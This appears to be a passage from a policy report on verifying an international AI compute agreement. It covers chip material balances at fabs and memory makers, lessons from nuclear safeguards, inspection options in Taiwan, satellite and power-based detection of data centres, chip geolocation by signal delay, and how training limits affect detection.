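Suppose a fab starts 30,000 wafers a month, or 360,000 a year, and gets 43 good dies from each AI wafer. A government that secretly wanted 100,000 accelerators with two dies each would need 200,000 dies. That is about 4,650 wafers, or 1.3% of the fab's yearly output.

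A wafer spends about three months in the fab, so roughly 90,000 are there at any time. If the fab ships 345,000 wafers in a year and scraps 10,350, the balance is

90,000 + 360,000 − 345,000 − 10,350 − 90,000 = 4,650

Inspectors who overestimated the closing stock by 5% would see almost no gap. TSMC tracks every wafer with its own software, so its records should be far more accurate than that. But a government hiding chips could order the company to falsify those records.

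The fab could also report every wafer correctly but lie about the yield. If it made only AI dies, it could hide 200,000 of them by reporting 42.4 good dies per wafer instead of 43. The reported yield would fall from 67.2% to 66.3%, a change that could easily pass for normal variation.

The hidden dies are useless until someone packages them. Packaging them all takes 10,000 CoWoS wafers, at ten packages per interposer wafer, and 800,000 HBM stacks, at eight per accelerator. The stacks are worth about $300 million at the $3,000 per package assumed earlier.

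The gap in the memory count is no larger, as a percentage, than the gap at the fab. If the whole fab made AI dies, 800,000 stacks would also be 1.3% of the memory its output needed. The memory count is more reliable because inspectors can count finished, tested stacks one by one, without estimating a yield.

Several counts are also harder to cheat than one. Suppose inspectors have a 25% chance of noticing the missing dies at the fab, an 80% chance at the packaging plant and an 80% chance at the memory makers. If the counts are independent, the chance that all three miss the diversion is

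0.75 × 0.20 × 0.20 = 3%

The fab count alone would miss the diversion 75% of the time. TSMC runs both the fab and most of the packaging, so it could falsify the two sets of records to agree. If it did, only the memory count would be independent, and the chance of missing the diversion would rise to 20%. The memory count is so useful because most HBM comes from companies other than TSMC, in a country with a different government. A cheating government would have to corrupt those companies' records too, or find unmonitored memory.

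Even three counts can't detect small diversions. A thousand accelerators need only 47 wafers, which fit in two boxes of 25. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 1,000 H100s could reach the draft agreement's training limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days. Inspectors would have to follow individual chips, not just compare totals, to prevent diversions of this size.

### Lessons from nuclear safeguards

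The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses material balances to check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Operators declare what enters, leaves and stays in each plant, and inspectors verify a sample. The IAEA monitors more than 700 facilities, far more than the number of fabs that make AI chips.

A small percentage error in measurement can also hide a dangerous amount of material from IAEA inspectors. Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year from used reactor fuel. A 1% measurement error would be 80 kg, and the IAEA treats 8 kg as enough for one bomb. If the fab in the example made only AI dies, 1% of its output would be enough for about 77,000 accelerators.

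The IAEA therefore doesn't rely on balances alone. Scher and colleagues quote its figures of more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals worldwide. The agency also advises on designing plants that are easy to inspect. Chipmakers could adopt all these methods, and it would be cheaper to plan cameras and seals into TSMC's new packaging plants than to add them later.

Other parts of nuclear accountancy don't carry over:

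- **Detection.** Plutonium gives off radiation, and particles of it can stay on surfaces for years. A chip that has left a building leaves no comparable trace.
- **Definitions.** Plutonium doesn't change, but companies release new accelerators every year. Inspectors would have to keep revising their definition of an AI chip.
- **Output.** Physics limits how much plutonium a reactor can make from its fuel. A fab can improve its yield within months, so last year's figure is a poor check on this year's.

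Chip inspectors have some advantages over nuclear inspectors. They can switch on a finished accelerator, test it and record its identity, whereas nuclear inspectors can't put a serial number on a plutonium solution. Chips also become outdated within years, while plutonium remains usable in weapons for much longer, so a missed diversion of chips matters less over time.

Scher and colleagues also cite the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which let US and Soviet inspectors watch the gates of former missile factories. They could weigh vehicles large enough to hold a missile and X-ray some of them. Gate checks are less effective for chips because chips take up so little space. The 4,650 wafers in the example fill 186 boxes and weigh about 1.5 tonnes, so they would fit in a single lorry, and inspectors would have to examine every load.

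### Who could inspect in Taiwan

Inspectors would have to do most of the fab and packaging counts in Taiwan. Most governments don't recognise it as a state, and China, which claims the island, would help lead the agreement.

Nuclear inspectors have worked around this problem for decades. Taiwan's government ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970, but a year later the United Nations and the IAEA recognised Beijing as the government of China. Scher and colleagues don't count Taiwan as a party to the treaty, though it has said it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles. The IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear plants under a three-way agreement with Taiwan and the United States. Scher and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for chips.

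The nuclear arrangement has depended on American pressure as well as inspections. In 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist and CIA informant, fled to the United States with evidence of a weapons programme. Washington then made Taiwan shut down its research reactor. The United States has similar influence over TSMC, which depends on American equipment, software and customers.

An AI agreement would be harder to arrange, because China would have to trust the results. There are at least four options:

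- **US inspectors** would be the easiest for Taiwan to accept and the hardest for China. TSMC might object as well, because the US government bought about a tenth of its competitor Intel in 2025.
- **Chinese inspectors** would give Beijing the most confidence. Taiwan would almost certainly refuse, since it imprisons people who pass core chip technology to China.
- **Inspectors from other countries** could work for the agreement's technical body. States can refuse individual IAEA inspectors, and a similar rule would let Taiwan keep out Chinese nationals. China could still receive the totals and camera recordings.
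- **Counts outside Taiwan** would avoid part of the dispute. Inspectors in South Korea could count the HBM that leaves for Taiwan, and others could count accelerators when they reach server factories in Mexico or the United States. This would miss memory from Micron's plant in Taichung and any accelerators that stayed on the island.

Combining the last two seems most realistic. Inspectors from other countries could begin in Taiwan's packaging and test plants, where they would see fewer of TSMC's secrets, and compare their totals with the Korean memory count. Beijing might still object to any agreement Taiwan signed in its own name. The IAEA lists the island as "Taiwan, China", a name Taiwan's government dislikes.

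### What a production count would miss

**Phone chips** are made in the same fabs as AI chips, so a fab could record some AI wafers as phone wafers. Cameras would make this harder, but a reliable count would have to cover the phone wafers too. Apple and other phone companies would then have to reveal their order volumes to inspectors for an agreement that isn't about their products.

A fab could hide even more chips as **scrap**. In the earlier example of partly faulty dies, a wafer had 43 flawless dies but 61 usable ones. A fab that declared only the flawless dies could call the other 18 scrap and keep them. It would collect 200,000 from about 11,000 wafers, or 11 days of production. Inspectors would have to watch the destruction of rejected dies. The draft agreement requires this for defective AI chips, and an annex could clarify that this includes bare dies.

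A count of new production would miss **chips already sold**. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI can assign 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100 equivalents to particular large companies. Another 1.1 million are in Chinese hands, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. New production will soon make chips already sold a small share of the total, but Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share.

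**China's own supply chain** would need separate inspections. Counting EUV machines would not work at SMIC, which has none, and counting HBM would miss the Huawei accelerators that use slower memory. Inspectors would also have to decide what counts as one fab. SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-a-Mole* describes two SMIC fabs joined by a bridge that carries wafers between them. US export rules treated them as separate sites, but they could operate as one, so a balance would have to cover both.

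China and other countries might also build fabs that they didn't declare. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) recommends watching for new fabs being built and controlling the supply of machines and wafers. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret fab for frontier AI chips is infeasible today because it would be too large and complex. They expect building one to become easier if developers learn to train dangerous models with fewer or simpler chips.

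**New sites** in more countries would add to inspectors' work. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments should keep the chip supply chain concentrated, and allow chipmaking equipment only into countries likely to accept inspections. Such concentration conflicts with the aim of making chip supplies less vulnerable to an earthquake or blockade in Taiwan.

The conflict is smaller if existing companies build the new plants in countries that join the agreement. TSMC's Arizona fabs add buildings to inspect, but inspectors would already know the company, and the United States would be a member. A new company with its own fab, packaging line and memory supplier would be a bigger problem, because inspectors could not check its figures against another company's records.

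## How data centres can be found and checked

Counting chips at the factory doesn't locate the millions that companies have already installed, so inspectors would have to look for those in data centres. Large AI data centres are easy to see from above because they need so much cooling equipment, and by November 2026 researchers using mostly public sources had located about 45% of the world's AI computing capacity. Small sites look like ordinary commercial buildings. Inspectors need access to learn what the chips inside any building are doing, because satellite images can't show it.

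### Finding a site

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the institute builds its database of AI data centres. Most searches start with an announcement, a news story or an existing list. For example, Epoch learned of Amazon data centres in Mississippi from the New York Times. Knowing that some were in Madison County, the researchers searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land and recognised buildings like Amazon's in Indiana. Searches also turn up other sites nearby, such as the new Amazon and Microsoft sites the researchers found while looking for a Meta site in New Albany, Ohio.

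An AI data centre has cooling units on its roof or around its walls, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation nearby. Factories and warehouses may have one of these features but rarely have all three. A large building with only lorries and loading bays around its edges is probably a warehouse.

Permits add details that images can't show. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so US operators normally need an air permit, which lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Companies often install enough generators to run the whole site at its peak, so their total capacity is a useful estimate of the site's power. The estimate is becoming less reliable because many of the largest AI sites now have much less backup. Applications may also include blueprints and the number of planned buildings, but plans change, and many countries publish no permits online.

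### From cooling fans to chips

Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so a data centre's cooling capacity is a good guide to its computing power. Epoch AI compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and built a model that predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its floor area, and the number and width of its fans. The estimate for a site is then

IT power = number of units × capacity per unit / cooling overhead

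The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. To get the power of the whole facility, Epoch usually multiplies IT power by 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other companies.

One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI's model gives them a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. A permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to 211.7 MW of cooling. If the overhead factor is between 1 and 1.2, the towers can cool 175–210 MW of IT equipment. Epoch AI puts the IT power of the whole Omaha site at 237 MW.

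The number of chips follows from the power:

number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × 1.74)

The formula multiplies each chip's rated power by 1.74 to cover the rest of the server and other IT equipment. The first building at Abilene has 103 MW of IT power. With Blackwell chips rated at 1,200 watts, the formula gives about 49,000 chips, equal to roughly 125,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). If the building held H100s at 1.5 kW each instead, it would have 69,000 H100e. An observer who guesses the wrong chip can therefore misjudge the building's computing capacity by almost half, even with a perfect power estimate.

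When Epoch doesn't know the chip type, it looks at which chips the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. This works well for Google, which mostly uses its own TPUs, but less well for a developer with several tenants, who may each bring different hardware.

### How far off the estimates are

In two cases, Epoch AI obtained the true cooling capacity of a site, and its model's estimate was almost exactly right. In other cases, it compared the model's estimate with a separate one, such as one based on a known number of chips, and the model's figure was between 77% and 118% of the separate estimate. These results probably overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch adjusted the model using the same data. Judging by product specifications, a cooling unit's real capacity could be half or double the prediction, depending on how the operator runs it.

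Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates of computing capacity to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true value for record-setting sites and 1.5 for the rest. A smaller site listed at 200,000 H100e could therefore have between 133,000 and 300,000, and about one in five such sites would fall outside that range. Opening dates are uncertain by about three months for record-setting sites and six months for the others.

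The largest errors come from misidentifying equipment. Epoch's first estimate for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin was 1.5 GW, far too much for its size, because the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. The cooling model can't measure Amazon's standard buildings, which can each hold tens of thousands of chips, because they have no obvious fans outside.

Independent evidence helps to catch such mistakes. For Abilene, Epoch had six estimates of facility power, based on substations, cooling equipment, gas turbines and other sources. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch settled on 147 MW.

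### Checking what companies say

Satellite images can also be used to check announcements. The Federation of American Scientists' 2026 study *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* followed a 100 MW data centre that Khazna was building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. In October 2024 Khazna said it had broken ground, and a free satellite image from the day before showed disturbed soil and the outline of the site. In April 2025 the company announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the frame did not look close to complete until August.

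Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but its timetable also slipped. The company first said the data centre would operate by the third quarter of 2025, then gave December 2026 for the first phase. According to the study, most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to opening, so an outsider could have doubted the original date without buying any images.

The study also looked at Colossus 1 in Memphis. The local utility had published the capacity of one new substation, 150 MW. A third substation looked about the same size, which the utility confirmed when it later announced another 150 MW. Estimates for the site based on cooling equipment had a much wider range, about 200–500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW. The study's author had worked on Epoch's database, so the study is not an independent test of Epoch's method.

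Counting the equipment outside a data centre works better than estimating what is inside. xAI removed some of the extra gas turbines at Colossus 1 after complaints, and an image from October 2025 showed 12 turbines, within its limit of 15. Inspectors could check a limit on generators or cooling towers in the same way, without entering the site.

Images show less about a data centre once it is finished. Cars in the car park show only that staff are there. Moving fans and water vapour can show that a building is running, as they did at Huawei's Horinger campus. Thermal images may help too. In March 2026, SatVu launched a satellite with a thermal resolution of 3.5 metres, sharp enough to pick out warm roofs and chillers. None of these signs would show which model the chips were training.

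### How much of the world's capacity researchers have located

The share on Epoch's map has tripled in a year.

| Date | Sites | Share of world AI computing capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Early November 2025 | 13 | About 15% (2.5 million of roughly 15 million H100e) |
| 31 March 2026 | Not stated | 26% (5.2 million of 20.2 million H100e) |
| 16 September 2026 | 86 | 44% |
| 6 November 2026 | Not stated | 45% (90% interval 30–78%) |

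The November 2025 figure is from Epoch AI's launch of the database, and the September 2026 figure is from Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Koopmanschap and Barten write that Epoch had located 15% of 20.2 million chips, but they seem to have combined the 2025 share with the 2026 total. Epoch reported that it had located 26% of that total.

Later data roughly support the 45% estimate. In late November 2026, Epoch AI covered 99 sites with 15.7 GW of IT power, or about 15.7 million H100e by the rule of thumb. That is 48% of the 33 million extrapolated earlier for the end of September, well inside Epoch's interval.

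The other half is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch leaves out most older sites, has searched the United States far more thoroughly than other countries, and looks for large sites first. It warns that many data centres below 100 MW could together hold a lot of computing capacity. The rapid rise from 26% to 44% also suggests that much of the missing capacity is easy to find once someone looks.

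### Why small sites are harder to find

In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten concluded that if nobody is trying to hide data centres, those above about 10 MW are mostly detectable by outsiders, and detection becomes much harder below that size.

| Size | Power | Typical cooling | Buildings with similar cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly very large buildings |
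| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 H100e | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings |

Cooling towers are economical only above about 5–10 MW. A 10 MW AI data centre can fit into a building of 2,000 square metres, where a row of towers looks out of place. Only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A 100 kW data centre fits into a 12-metre container and has nothing unusual on the outside.

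**Power records** can help identify a data centre because it uses electricity at a fairly steady rate day and night, unlike an office or a shop. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also use power steadily, and the US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10 GW. Small data centres are harder to distinguish, since the electricity use of a 100 kW site resembles that of a supermarket with many refrigerators. Meter readings also measure actual use instead of capacity, so a 10 MW site may appear as 6–8 MW.

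Power records are most useful when combined with images. A plain building that uses 8 MW around the clock is worth a closer look, even if it has no visible cooling towers.

Koopmanschap and Barten's 10 MW threshold has little evidence behind it. It comes from researcher Joshua Clymer's test of an image classifier, a program that decides whether a satellite image shows a data centre. The classifier recognised every site above 10 MW and missed all four below it, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The test included no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, and four misses are too few to show that small sites are undetectable. A classifier that could find half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold depends on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

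Finding a data centre in a whole country is also harder than recognising one in a picture. The United States has about 6 million commercial buildings. If a classifier wrongly flagged one in a thousand, analysts would have 6,000 false alarms to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of only 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide. This may be why the Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts can find even very large sites in satellite images without a lead from another source.

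Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a determined government could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though they think the upper end would be difficult.

### Asking a chip where it is

A chip can also help to prove its own location. A server at a known place sends it a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key that only it holds. The server measures how long the reply takes. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so a reply after t milliseconds puts the chip within

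150 × t km

of the server. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed, so the true limit is closer to 100 × t km.

Suppose a server in Singapore receives a reply from a chip in Johor after 3 ms. The chip must be within 450 km, and southern China is almost 2,000 km away, so it can't be in China. A reply after 20 ms would prove much less, because the chip could be 3,000 km away or nearby on a slow network. The method can therefore show that a chip is close to a server but not that it is far from one.

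Accuracy depends mainly on how close the servers are and how directly the network connects them to the chip. Each extra millisecond of delay adds 100–150 km to the radius of the area where the chip could be. Several servers in different directions can narrow that area, usually enough to tell Malaysia from China. It would not be enough to tell Hong Kong from Shenzhen, just across the border, or one building in Johor from another.

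The check also works only while the chip is on and connected. A chip that doesn't respond may be in a warehouse, broken or in another country, so inspectors would have to find out why. Even a correct location doesn't show who is using the chip over the internet.

Nvidia announced software in December 2025 that estimates where its chips are. Reuters reported that the software uses the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, and that it would be available first for Blackwell chips. Customers choose whether to install it. A cloud company could use it to show regulators that its chips are where they should be, but a smuggler has no reason to install it.

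US law did not require location checks when Nvidia announced the tool. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan had recommended exploring them. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress that May, would require exporters to equip advanced chips with location verification within 180 days of it becoming law. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip, and pointed to American calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A country may therefore find it hard to accept a location check run by a rival country's company, even if the check reveals nothing else.

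### What inspectors could learn inside

An inspector inside a data hall could quickly settle the questions that satellite images leave open by identifying the chips, counting the racks and comparing a sample with the register. These checks would replace an estimate that may be off by a factor of 1.5, but they wouldn't show what the chips had been calculating.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to detect violations of such agreements. The working paper calls these methods layers because each could in principle work without the others. It covers projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months.

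| Layer | How it would work | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep records of their work for confidential analysis | Some features are common, but serious technical problems remain |
| Network taps | Devices read the data that chips exchange and compare it with the declared work | Needs development, could work with existing chips |
| Power meters and other sensors | Readings show how much computing took place, and trusted computers repeat samples of the declared work | Needs development, could work with existing chips |
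| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Could start with little preparation |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Could start with little preparation |
| National intelligence | Each country gathers its own evidence | Already exists, but other countries can't easily check the results |

Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to these layers. They expect states could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers have made substantial progress. The three layers that rely on people are more mature, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are, so a secret project with 20 trusted engineers might never produce a whistleblower.

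The technical layers need high precision because a small error in a power-meter check can hide a large amount of computing. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 10,000 H100s can perform 10²⁴ operations in 1.2 days. If inspectors compared a month of power readings from a site with 10,000 H100s with the owner's account of its work, a 5% error in the comparison would let the owner hide a day and a half of computing, which is more than 10²⁴ operations. The Abilene campus, with about a million H100e, could reach that number in 17 minutes. At sites of this size, inspectors can't rely on totals and have to examine the jobs themselves.

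Harack, Trager and colleagues are more optimistic, concluding in their Oxford report that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology. The two reports are compatible if the agreement's rules are simple. Inspectors can check the power supply to confirm that a data centre is switched off, and can use a register and cameras to enforce a limit on the number of chips. To check a rule about which models a company may train, they need the taps, sensors or chip features that Baker and colleagues consider unfinished.

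Scher and Thiergart estimate that secure chip identities would take one to three years to develop. Tools that confidentially analyse a company's training work would probably take at least as long, because researchers still have to solve some of the underlying problems.

### Sovereignty, secrecy and smaller training runs

The methods that reveal the most about a data centre also require the most consent. Satellites can photograph a site in any country without permission, but aircraft need permission to enter a country's airspace, power records have to come from a cooperative utility, and inspectors need the consent of both the host government and the owner. In Abu Dhabi or Johor, one government controls the land and another licenses the chips, and the tenants may come from a third country. An agreement would have to settle which of these parties can refuse an inspection.

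Secrecy is a greater problem at data centres than at packaging plants, because the computers contain the AI models. A company could lose years of work if an inspector's device leaked one. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides examine each device beforehand and analyse the data on small clusters that they guard jointly. They also warn that badly designed verification could concentrate information and power in the hands of whoever runs it. After the attacks in the Gulf, even a complete register of data centre addresses can be sensitive, because attackers could use it to choose targets.

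**Falling computing needs** could eventually defeat detection from outside. Proposed AI agreements set very different limits on training. Koopmanschap and Barten list a ban above 10²⁴ operations in the draft by Scher and colleagues, 10²⁵ in a proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues, and 10²⁷ in two others. The table shows how long sites of different sizes would need to reach each limit, assuming the same H100 speed as above.

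| Site | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s (10 MW) | 1.2 days | 12 days | 3.3 years |
| 1,000 H100s (1 MW) | 12 days | 4 months | 33 years |
| 100 H100s (100 kW) | 4 months | 3.3 years | 330 years |

With a training limit of 10²⁷ operations, satellites can find almost any site that matters, because a site below 10 MW would need more than three years to exceed the limit. With a limit of 10²⁴, a container full of chips could exceed it in four months. If developers learn to train the same model with a tenth of the computing, governments would have to lower a limit of 10²⁷ to 10²⁶ to keep it equally strict, and a 10 MW site could exceed the new limit in four months.

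A strict limit would therefore depend on tracking new chips from the factory. If tracking works, governments would need to search for hidden sites mainly when the agreement begins, since no new chips could reach those sites afterwards and the old ones would gradually wear out. Each year the agreement is delayed adds to the number of chips they would have to find.
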